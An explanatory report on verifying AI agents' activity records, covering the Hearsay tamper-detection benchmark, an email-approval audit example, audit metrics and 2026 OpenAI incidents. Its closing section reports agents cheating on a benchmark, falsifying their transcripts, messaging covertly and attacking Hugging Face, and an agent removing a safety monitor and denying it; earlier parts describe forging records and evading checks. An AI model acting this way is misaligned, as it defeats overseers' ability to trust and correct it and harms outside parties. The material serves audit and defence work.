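For the Hearsay benchmark, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses (aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks are small projects that reproduce faults from production software, such as a "dry run" option that writes data when it should change nothing. The other six come from bug reports for the open-source projects Django, Sphinx and pytest. Each task has a known fault and a test that fails until the fault is fixed. No run lasted more than seven minutes.

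| Set of runs | Model doing the work | Harnesses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Claude Sonnet 5 | All five | 140 |
| Second-driver | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All five | 140 |
| Third-vendor | GPT-5.5 | aider, mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent | 84 |

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records as outside examiners would. With each record they received two files that the benchmark had written, one with the failing test's output before the run and one with the final change to the code. They had to say what steps the agent took, what the fault was and whether the agent had fixed it, and whether someone had altered the record afterwards.

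The readers also had to quote the passages they relied on and say whether each was corroborated or only the agent's narration. A program labelled the same passages by where they appeared in the record. It generally counted tool output and the two benchmark files as corroborated, and the agent's own words as narration. In one record, for example, a tool result confirms that a test file is unchanged, which the program labels as corroborated. The agent then writes "All checks pass", which the program labels as narration.

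The label "corroborated" is a loose one, since the harness also recorded the tool output and could have changed it. Under a stricter measure that counts only the two benchmark files, 16% to 22% of the readers' citations had support from outside the harness.

### What readers could and could not tell

| Reader | Named the fault | Citations it called corroborated | Citations labelled corroborated | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
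|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 86.7% | 68.8% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96.2% | 41.1% | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94.0% | 48.4% | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 36.5% | 9.6% |

The records helped Claude Sonnet 5 identify what had gone wrong. With them, it named the fault in 91% of the primary runs, compared with 17% when it had only the final code and 64% with only the two benchmark files. These percentages depend on the grader. Three models graded the answers, and the 91% is their majority verdict, but the strictest grader's figure was 72% and the most lenient's was 97%. The primary runs were also Claude Sonnet 5's own work, though it still named the fault in 83% of the runs by DeepSeek and 88% of those by GPT-5.5.

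All three models overstated the share of their citations that were corroborated. Their figures exceeded the labelling program's by 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. When people applied the labelling rule to a sample of 100 citations, they agreed with the program on 82. In seven of the other cases, they marked a passage as narration where the program had marked it as corroborated, so the true gap may be a little wider. Dai and colleagues correctly predicted that the gap would reappear in the GPT-5.5 runs, where Claude Sonnet 5 marked 89.6% of its citations as corroborated and the program marked 60.1%.

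A model can therefore find the right fault but explain poorly what evidence supports that finding. If such a model filled in the verification statuses in an audit trail, it might mark a claim "supported" when the evidence was the agent's own statement of the same claim.

The Hearsay experiment tested whether readers notice tampering. A program altered copies of 115 records, deleting an entry in 46 of them, rewriting one in 28 and adding an invented one in 41. Gemini flagged more altered copies than any other reader, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered records, so a warning from it is weak evidence of tampering. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling the two apart, flagging about half of the altered copies and 5% of the unaltered records. The human panel missed almost two-thirds of the alterations.

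DeepSeek detected deletions least often. It flagged 80% of the records with an invented entry but only 22% of those with a missing one, barely more than the 20% of unaltered records it flagged. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 66% of the inventions and 39% of the deletions. Deletions may be harder to detect because they can leave a consistent record, while an invented entry may contradict something else in it.

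### A valid hash chain on 28 false records

The program altered those copies after the runs had ended. A harness could also write a record that was false from the start. Dai and colleagues created this case by modifying aider and running it 28 times. In 14 runs, the modified aider left the model's first reply out of the record. In the other 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had never produced, with the claim that the whole test suite had been rerun and "every test passes".

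A hash chain covered each record, and it verified on all 28, since nobody had changed the text after the harness wrote it.

Claude Sonnet 5 read the 14 records with the invented paragraph and quoted it every time as the agent's own report. It labelled the paragraph as narration, so it did not treat the test results as proven. An investigator who relied on these records would blame the agent's model for a false claim that came from the harness.

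The wording of the question made a difference. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 directly whether each record was a faithful account, it objected to all 14 invented paragraphs because the record contained no output from the supposed test run. But it also objected to 5 of 13 honest records, and it could not reliably recognise omissions, objecting to only 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply.

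### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model to get instructions, and it has to start programs and change files to carry them out, regardless of what it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues used separate programs to record both kinds of activity. A proxy, a program that passes messages between the harness and the model, saves every request and reply. Another program monitors the environment and records each process that starts, each file that changes and, in a later version, each process's exit code.

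Both write to a ledger that the harness does not control. The ledger only accepts new entries, a hash chain links them, and a public service timestamps the latest one. Another small program copies the harness's own record as it grows, which exposes any later edit to that record.

The comparison is made in units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, one set of instructions for a tool, or one tool output as the harness sent it to the model. The first check looks for omissions, which are units in the ledger that are missing from the harness's record. The second, called the reverse check, looks for inventions and rewritten passages, which are units in the record that are missing from the ledger. A rewrite can show up in both checks, because the original text is missing from the record and the new text is missing from the ledger.

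Suppose a harness adds "all 212 tests pass" to the end of its record, although the model's last reply was only that it had edited the module. The first check passes because the record contains everything in the ledger. The reverse check flags the added sentence because it has no counterpart in the model traffic, so no reader has to judge whether it sounds plausible.

Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code for splitting a file into units. Most also need exemptions for text that the harness writes itself, such as a note that it did not carry out an action. An exemption depends on where a unit sits in the record or how the harness handled it, never on its wording, which a forger could copy. Apart from these rules, the mechanism takes about 230 lines of code.

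Before Hearsay, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that watches an agent from outside, without changing the agent's code. It reads the traffic between the agent and its model and monitors processes through the operating system. In three tasks with Claude Code, it slowed the work by 2.9% on average. AgentSight links the model's instructions to the system activity that follows, and a second model looks for suspicious patterns. It does not compare these observations with the harness's own record. Dai and colleagues added that comparison.

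### How many alterations the two checks found

| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which aider wrote a false record | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records from the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs of cline and opencode, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

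The held-out test resembles an auditor's job because the checks ran on one record at a time, without comparing altered copies with the originals. The records came from runs that the researchers had not used to write the unit rules. The checks flagged 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 inventions.

The single false alarm in that test is partly a result of fitting the rules to the data, because Dai and colleagues extended the list of exemptions after reading the held-out records. With only the three exemptions they had named in advance, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the model side of the ledger has no copy of it. The researchers had written an exemption for this in one record format, and it was reasonable to extend it to two more.

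They therefore ran a cleaner test, committing every rule and exemption to a repository before the first of the 84 GPT-5.5 runs so that they could not adjust them later. The two checks detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The first check found gaps in 15 of those unaltered records, where SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls.

To check that the reverse check wasn't simply too lenient to raise alarms, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different task, and it flagged every one. Zero false alarms in 84 records is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence and treating the runs as independent. An organisation with thousands of runs a day would need a larger test to know how many false alarms to expect.

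The total of 52 out of 56 for cline and opencode also includes a later correction. Opencode stores its records in a database, and the researchers' registered scoring program could not read the exported text properly, so it found only three of opencode's eight omissions. After the researchers decoded the export, the same check found all eight. Without the correction, the total would be 47 out of 56.

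Dai and colleagues also tested the reverse check against a model that knew the rules and tried to add one false entry to each record without detection. The check caught 65 of 100 attempts over two rounds. The researchers repaired it after the first round, and the repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second. But the repaired version also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records, while the original had flagged none.

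### Why the ledger needs both sides

A harness could give the model the same false information that it writes in the record. The model traffic would then match the record, and neither check would find a discrepancy.

The Hearsay experiment used mini-SWE-agent for this case. When a test failed, a small added program replaced the output with a passing result before either the model or the record received it. Of the 14 runs, 11 had a failing result to replace. Each time, the model side of the ledger contained the false result because the harness had sent it.

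The environment side contained the *exit code*, a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero normally means success, and test programs return another number when a test fails. The exit code came directly from the test process, so the harness could not change it. Comparing exit codes with the recorded results revealed the false pass in all 11 runs and flagged nothing in 14 ordinary ones.

The agent repaired the fault in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly concluded from the record alone that the fault was still there, but when it also had the ledger, it said the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a reader may trust a false line more when it also appears in a second source. The exit codes were useful because a program automatically compared them with the record.

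In the primary runs, the ledger did not help readers name the fault either. Claude Sonnet 5 named it in 89% of runs with the ledger and 91% without, a difference well within the margin of error.

Model traffic can establish that an agent made a claim, but not that the claim is true. In the 212-test example, the proxy would have saved the 14:03 message word for word, so if the programmer later disputed it, nobody could say that the harness had invented it. To judge whether the claim was true, she would need the environment-side records, which would show a test process ending with exit code zero at 13:40 and a change to the payment module at 13:52. If the ledger was complete for those minutes, these two entries would be independent evidence that no test covered the final edit.

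Even with both sides, some content exists only in the harness's record. For the last tool output of a run, the ledger has the exit code but not the text. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the checks missed one case where the researchers had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a closing test result. This gap matters because an agent's final report often rests on the last test it ran. The exit code would show whether that test failed, but it would not reveal a changed count, such as 212 tests recorded when only 180 had run. The reverse check also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, because no other party has a record of what they should contain.

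### When the second writer misses something

A second writer's record can also be incomplete. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a design for storing evidence about agents' work, notes that any recording method captures only the calls that reach it. If a harness contacted the model by another route, those calls would be missing from the proxy's log.

In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to an isolated network whose only exit was the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. They also gave the two writers separate database accounts, so the harness's account could not add entries under the other writer's name. In the earlier runs, both writers shared one account, and a harness could have forged ledger entries, although none of the five did. The design provides less assurance without these restrictions.

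Even when no log is certain to be complete, it may be possible to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) adapts capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. In its simplest form, if one log contains n₁ actions, another contains n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. Suppose the logs contain 80 and 60 actions, with 48 in common. The estimated total is 100, but the two logs together contain only 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

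This simple formula assumes that the logs lose entries independently. If one crash stops both, they will miss the same actions and the estimate will be too low. In the paper's tests, the range estimated from two monitoring logs alone included the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. A record of the end state, meaning what the actions had changed, made it possible to count the missing ones. An auditor would learn from such an estimate roughly how many actions are missing, but not what they were.

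### Storage, the operator and the provider's copies

For the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. It actually stored 2.78 times as much, because mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. The proxy typically added about a millisecond to each model call.

Deciding whom to trust with the ledger is harder. Dai and colleagues treat the harness as the adversary and assume that the operator, who runs the surrounding system, is honest. The harness cannot edit ledger entries, but the owner of the database can remove that protection and rewrite them. In many companies, the same people run the harness and the database. If a customer disputes what the company's agent did, a ledger the company controls protects mainly against faults in the harness, and much less against tampering by the company.

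The model's provider can supply records that the operator does not control. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls within 24 hours. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the two checks gave the same results with either source.

Such copies do not always exist. According to OpenAI's *List Chat Completions*, customers can retrieve only the calls for which they had turned on storage. Under a Zero Data Retention agreement, OpenAI treats that setting as off even if a request tries to turn it on. OpenAI also keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and replies, but by default for no more than 30 days. In the later runs with cline and opencode, Dai and colleagues could retrieve only 426 of the 584 calls. All 426 matched, but there was no outside copy to check the other 158 against.

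An operator that wants to use the provider's copies as evidence has to arrange for storage before the work begins, and someone has to retrieve them before they expire. The copies cover only the model traffic, so they include exit codes and file changes only as the harness reported them to the model. If the harness had reported a failed test as a pass, the provider's copy would contain the same false result.

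## One claim about external email, checked against three logs

The Hearsay researchers had to build their second writer, but an organisation already has one for some actions. A company's outgoing email normally passes through a mail gateway, a server that delivers each message and keeps its own log. Zhao and colleagues use a gateway's log in a worked example of auditing a claim about an agent. They invented the firm, the emails and the logs for teaching, and ran no agent.

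In the example, a firm has an agent that reads and summarises one folder of documents and emails documents to people. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026, the agent sends an email with an attachment to press@example.net. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for that email.

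### Rewriting the firm's statement

Nobody can check the statement as written because it does not define approval or specify a period or any records. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when someone has fixed four things before reaching a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. A claim such as "our agent is safe" does not meet these conditions.

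They adapted the idea from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. Before accepting a job under that standard, a practitioner asks whether there are suitable criteria and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. For the email claim, the four elements are:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3. Each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant (a recorded permission) that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. |
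| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish one violation; supported if they cover every such email and each one complied; otherwise undecidable |

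The rewritten claim, that every email in this group met version 3 of P-7, is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments. An agent could paste a confidential document into the body of such an email without affecting the verdict. A client who is told that the claim is "supported" also needs to see the rewritten version.

Fixing the rule in advance also prevents the firm from changing it later. Otherwise, once the email to the press address was discovered, the firm might argue that a click in the chat window had counted as approval.

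### Confirmations and grants

P-7's definition of approval relies on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a person without knowing the person's password. The person signs in to an authorization server and approves a request. The server then issues a token, which the program presents when it acts. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use OAuth and related standards for agents, in a model called an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). An agent can also obtain a token for itself without a person's involvement, but P-7 does not count that token as approval.

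Many agents ask for confirmation in their own window before they do something sensitive. Under AIMS, this confirmation doesn't authorise the action unless the agent ties it to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server could send a notification to the user's phone for approval. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol they suggest for this does not fit mid-task confirmations well, and that more design work may be needed. This is a practical difficulty because an agent may discover only partway through a job that it needs to email someone.

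AIMS is still a draft. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, several speakers supported it and one opposed it for the time being because he thought it conflated definitions. By September a working group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' document and replaced it with a draft of its own. Its requirements create no legal duty and apply only to organisations that choose to implement it.

P-7 lets one grant list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. Some people would object that a person should approve every email separately. Zhao and colleagues reply that constant prompts may lead people to approve without thinking, and that an auditor can still check a batch grant if it names the recipient and documents. They do not measure how people behave under either arrangement. Either kind of grant covers the attachment but not what the agent writes in the email.

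### Five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues vary the evidence to show how the verdict changes. In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although its task involves a single outside lawyer. The auditor can report that the agent has more access than it needs. But the March claim is undecidable, because the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent.

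States B to E each concern one email:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: tx-19 | Sent under grant g-5531 | A user approved g-5531 for this recipient and attachment | Delivered, with the same recipient and attachment | Met P-7 |
| C: tx-23 | Sent after a confirmation in the chat window, with no grant | Complete for the relevant period, with no matching grant | Delivered, with the same attachment | Violated P-7 |
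| D: tx-31 | Sent, with no grant or matching identifier | Lost for that hour | Cannot show whether a grant existed | Undecidable |
| E: a fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the server logged the user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the send at 10:02:14 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The gateway also calculated the attachment's fingerprint itself, so the auditor does not have to rely on the agent to know which file went out. These records cover only one email, so the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way before marking the March claim as supported.

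The server's log has no entry of a grant for tx-23, the email to the press address. Any grant for that email should be in the log, which is complete for the period when the server could have issued one. The email therefore had no grant, and this one email contradicts the March claim.

The records contradict the claim that all the emails met P-7, but they do not show what the user understood or who is legally responsible. The chat window logged a confirmation under the account *user:alvarez*. The account's holder may well have meant to send the email, and a person may even have approved it in the everyday sense.

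For tx-31, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the server's log. The agent's entry also lacks a correlation identifier, a reference number that lets an auditor match entries for the same action across logs. The user may have approved a grant that no surviving record shows. The firm can't repair this gap, but it can log the identifier for every future email.

In the last state, the agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies. It contains three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its software did not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. P-7 covers only the agent's emails, so the missing grant proves a violation only if the agent sent the extra one. A gateway record of which program had connected could have settled this.

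The same problem would affect a work report. If the agent had told the firm that it sent three external emails, its own log would match the report, and only the gateway's log would give anyone a reason to ask about the fourth.

### Should a missing record count against the firm?

The firm's claim fails on tx-23 because the server's log for that period survived. If the storage migration had destroyed that log, tx-23 would be undecidable too. An operator can therefore get a better verdict under these rules by losing its records, which is a good reason to consider treating a missing record as a violation.

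Zhao and colleagues call that an error in the case of tx-31, because a grant can exist without appearing in the records. They have the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. They leave open who should bear the uncertainty when information is missing from a record, and whether such a gap should ever count as a violation.

Keeping the two findings separate ensures that "contradicted" always means there is evidence of a violation. But the other finding deters an operator only if it has consequences. A client could, for instance, require a supported claim before renewing a contract. The firm could then lose the contract because of its missing log, and nobody would have to record a violation that may not have happened.

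### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that no correct method can establish the March claim from the agent's log alone. They compare two possible histories of the same month, which they call worlds:

1. In World 1, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. The claim is true.
2. In World 2, the agent sends *a*, *b* and *c*. Email *c* has no grant, and the agent leaves it out of its log. The claim is false.
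3. The agent's log is identical in both worlds, with entries for *a* and *b*.
4. A checking rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1.
5. A rule that never returns a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable" in both.

World 1 is more uncomfortable for operators because the firm has followed its policy perfectly but can't prove it from its agent's log, however detailed the entries are.

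Signed, tamper-evident logs, which many vendors would offer as an answer, do not distinguish the two worlds in the example. The agent can sign *a* and *b* in both, and the signatures and hash chain will verify in both. A checkpoint held by an outsider does not help if it covers only the entries the agent submitted, because *c* was never among them. In the Hearsay experiment, a hash chain verified on all 28 false records.

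The gateway's log does differ between the two worlds, because it contains *c* only in World 2. That entry shows that the agent sent the email, but the auditor also needs the grant log to find out whether anyone had approved it.

### One exception against a whole month

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the records show that the agent sent one email covered by the policy, and the complete grant log contains no grant for it. If those records are accurate, the claim is false, no matter how many other emails the agent sent or what later records show about them.

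A "supported" verdict covers every email, including any the auditor doesn't know about. Ninety-nine matched emails would not be enough if a hundredth could have gone out unseen. Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for this verdict.

*Coverage* means having evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. An auditor can provide it by comparing the agent's log with an independent record of every relevant action. A delivery with no entry in the agent's log suggests an omission, while an entry with no delivery suggests that the email never went out. Financial auditors make the same distinction between completeness (every event is in the books) and occurrence (the events in the books happened).

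*Authorization* means that an independent record shows a person approved the details that determine what the action does. For P-7, those details are the recipient and the attachment. If the server had recorded only that a user let the agent "send an email", the entry would fit a message to the press as well as one to the outside lawyer.

The third condition, which follows from the two-worlds argument, is *completeness*, checked separately from integrity.

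Meeting all three conditions still may not be enough. The agent might also have been able to send documents from a webmail account, which would bypass the gateway, so the auditor would need evidence that no such route was open.

### What the proofs assume

In Zhao and colleagues' model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it did not take. The Hearsay researchers created records with invented entries, which break this assumption. The verdict on tx-23 also partly relies on this assumption. The gateway shows that the email went out, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. If the agent's software could invent entries, the auditor would need the gateway to identify the sender.

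The model also depends on the independent writers being accurate and the audited party being unable to alter their records. In the example, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. Both teams are independent of the team that runs the agent, but they work for the same firm, so an outside client would have to trust the firm not to alter all three logs.

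A third assumption is that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account holder. This could be wrong if someone else used an unlocked computer, or if an agent controlling the user's browser pressed the button. Kasselman and colleagues recommend sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys, and forbid giving the language model access to an agent's credentials. These measures make a false approval less likely but do not rule it out.

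### Scoring the records on five dimensions

*Auditable Agents*, an earlier framework from some of the same researchers, grades an agent's records instead of a particular claim. Nian and colleagues define five dimensions, each with two metrics, from what a finding has to include: the action, its context, whether it complied with a policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. The last column of the table applies the metrics to the four emails.

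| Dimension | Metrics | Result for the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions with any record. Record fidelity: the average share of the necessary fields in those records | Three of four emails are in the agent's log, so coverage is 0.75 |
| Lifecycle coverage | Phase coverage: the share of phases, such as approval and sending, that the record shows. Gap burden: the number of steps or amount of time it misses | For tx-31, phase coverage is 1/2 if a lost approval took place and 1 if none did |
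| Policy checkability | Decidability rate: the share of rules that the record can settle. Detection latency: the time from a violation until the record reveals it | For tx-23, latency is 26 days if the grant log first becomes available on 1 April |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: the share of actions traceable back to whoever started them. Chain depth: the average number of links recovered | At most 0.75, because nobody knows who sent the fourth email |
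| Evidence integrity | Strength: 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for signed. Verification cost: the time a check takes | The agent's log is at level 3, the highest |

The action coverage rate is the number of relevant actions with a record divided by the number of relevant actions:

ACR = 3 / 4 = 0.75

The total of 4 comes from the gateway because, as with Brömme's coverage measure, a total taken from the agent's own log would give a perfect score. The score would also be 3/3 if a person had sent the fourth email, because that email would not be one of the agent's actions. The auditor therefore can't be sure of the score without settling who sent it, the question left open in State E.

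The agent's log gets the top grade for integrity even though it may be missing a quarter of the emails. This is why Nian and colleagues score the dimensions separately and require a minimum on each. They don't say where to set the minimums. If a firm set the coverage minimum at 0.7, this log would pass, although a missing email could be the one that breaks the policy.

The phase coverage for tx-31 has two possible values because the metric cannot distinguish an approval that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that systems may need to log the start and end of each phase explicitly.

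### One missing field

Nian and colleagues' result about missing fields, described earlier for test runs, also applies to whole groups of rules. AIMS requires an audit entry to include, among other things, the agent's identifier, the user (if any), the tool, the requested action, the authorization decision and the time. Zhao and colleagues point out that this list omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient.

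Suppose the auditor has the grant log and an agent log with only the required fields, and the firm has three rules. The first is P-7, the second allows the agent to write only to the outside lawyer, and the third bans sending email at night. The auditor can determine compliance with only the third, so the decidability rate is 1/3. Logging another ten thousand emails in the same format would leave the rate at 1/3. Adding the recipient to each entry would make the second rule decidable, and adding the attachment's fingerprint would do the same for P-7.

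Kasselman and colleagues deliberately let each organisation choose its own policy format and compliance criteria. A firm that adopts AIMS must therefore still write its own version of P-7 and work out which fields the rule needs. Zhao and colleagues propose adding the action's details to the minimum fields and tying each approval to the exact details it covers.

### 617 findings and an 8.3-millisecond check

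Nian and colleagues argue that agent software is badly prepared for audits, citing a scan of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their scanner found 617 security problems and rated 269 of them (44%) as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

These figures measure security, not audit trails. A program could accept a dangerous command and still log it accurately, so the two are less closely connected than Nian and colleagues claim when they argue that a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. Some of the 617 may be false alarms. A later version of the tool produced 680 findings when it scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and an automatic review classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of the 615 concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives to extensions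 on purpose, so the false-positive rate for the six projects could be quite different.

Tests of Aegis suggest that better records add little delay. The program examines each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice, since a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also stopped all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

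A similar check could have held tx-23 until somebody approved a grant. Zhao and colleagues recommend this as a next step for their fictional firm: the gateway would check for a valid grant before delivering an email. The same check would both block emails without a grant and produce evidence. Aegis records which program made a call, but not always the full chain of agents and people behind it.

Recovering evidence afterwards is much harder. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in agents' text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote each passage. With all agent identifiers removed, the method correctly attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the material, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. It recovers authorship and not approvals, so it could not restore the missing grant for tx-31.

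Nian and colleagues developed all three tools themselves and tested them separately. They have not carried out a complete audit of a single system.

### Other claims about agents

Zhao and colleagues apply their method to six common claims. Besides the one about approval, they are:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Version identifiers for the model, tools and controls in the run record, matched with those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
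| Every external action is logged | A comparison in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy's text and version, checked against records of actions and approvals | Rules that depend on meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and a checkpoint held by another party, plus an independent record to test completeness | Whether anyone could tamper with the log, and events that no second record covers |
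| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | A named version, results for each data source, a simple baseline and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds in a new setting |

The paper illustrates the last claim with its own benchmark, CatchBench, which contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The task is to flag configurations that give an agent more access than it needs. A set of rules based on published security guidance achieved an overall F1 of 0.654, only slightly better than the 0.601 achieved by flagging every configuration. On two of the six sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. On another they scored 0.961, but a rule based only on the order in which the tools were listed scored 1.000. A buyer who saw only the overall score would learn little about how the rules might perform on the buyer's own agents.

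Zhao and colleagues have not tested whether auditors who use their method reach better verdicts, but they outline an experiment that could. The experimenter would plant known violations in a set of complete records, then delete fields, entries or the independent log, and re-sign the shortened agent log so that it still verified. Auditors would work from what was left. The experimenter would time each check and count both false reports of violations and correct verdicts, including correct answers of "undecidable".

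## Investigations at OpenAI in 2026 with missing and falsified records

Zhao and colleagues propose an experiment that deletes records on purpose to see how auditors cope. In 2026, investigators inside and outside OpenAI faced real gaps. A software fault had stopped part of a customer log for months. Agents in a security test had falsified some of their own transcripts. Other agents had filled a public wiki with messages, which a volunteer then deleted. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and denied it.

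### A gap in a customer audit log

Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can read an audit log of changes to their accounts, such as the creation of an access key or the removal of a user. In November 2025 OpenAI split a large program into smaller services. OpenAI later explained that one of them lacked a setting it needed to publish log entries, so the changes it handled did not appear in the log.

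OpenAI had an alarm for logging errors, but a second, unrelated fault had disrupted it. The company had no alarm for a drop in the number of entries. It learned of the gap from customers and opened an incident on 19 February 2026. Its engineers deployed a fix just over two hours later.

Recovering the old entries was harder because the fault had affected 18 types of entry, and neither OpenAI nor its cloud provider had kept a full history of changes to the database. Engineers rebuilt what they could from other stored data but could not restore the "actor" field, which identifies who made each change and from which network address. For six types of entry, they could recover only the latest change. If someone had raised a usage limit in December and lowered it in January, the restored log would show only the January change.

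Suppose an agent had reported in December that it had replaced a leaked access key and changed nothing else. The restored log might show that somebody deleted the old key and created a new one, but not that the agent did it. The log also could not establish whether the agent had changed anything else. OpenAI advised affected customers to consult their own identity and change-management logs, which separately record some of the same events.

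### How to detect missing entries

A log that has lost entries can look like a log from a quiet period. One way to tell them apart is to number the entries consecutively. If entry 4,126 follows entry 4,118, seven entries are missing.

This works only if the right program assigns the numbers. A log collector that numbered entries on arrival would have produced an unbroken series during the outage, because the lost entries never reached it. A separate counter in the faulty service would have revealed the gap only when that service logged its next entry in February. If all the services had shared one counter and numbered their entries before sending them, gaps would have appeared as soon as the healthy services logged something.

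A *heartbeat* is a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals even when it has nothing else to record. If each service had sent one every minute through the same channel as its audit entries, the lack of heartbeats from the new service would have been obvious within minutes. But the monitoring program needs a list of the services that should send heartbeats, and someone has to update that list whenever engineers split a service.

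A volume alarm compares the number of entries in a log with the usual number. Suppose OpenAI's customers together create an average of ten keys an hour. If they act independently and at a steady rate, the probability of an hour with no new keys is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so an empty hour is good evidence of a fault. For a single customer whose log averages two entries a month, the probability of an empty month is e^(−2), or about 14%, so that customer could not conclude much from one.

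Real traffic also falls at night and over holidays, so the alarm should compare each hour with similar hours in the past. It should count each type of entry separately, since the total may fall only slightly when one service stops. OpenAI has since added an alarm that makes this comparison for each event type. It is also storing the actor's details in its database so that it has a second source if the log fails again.

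An engineer could also compare the log with the database. A key that exists in the database but has no creation entry in the log is direct evidence of a gap, even in a period with little activity. An alarm that sounds only when something goes wrong is also silent when it is broken, so it needs a regular test. A program could create and delete a dummy key every hour and check that both entries appear.

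### What the investigators of the Hugging Face attack received

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an internal server, and roughly 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

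Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for a way to cheat. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they also tried to falsify the transcripts. iTnews reported in *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* that the scorer made no such check.

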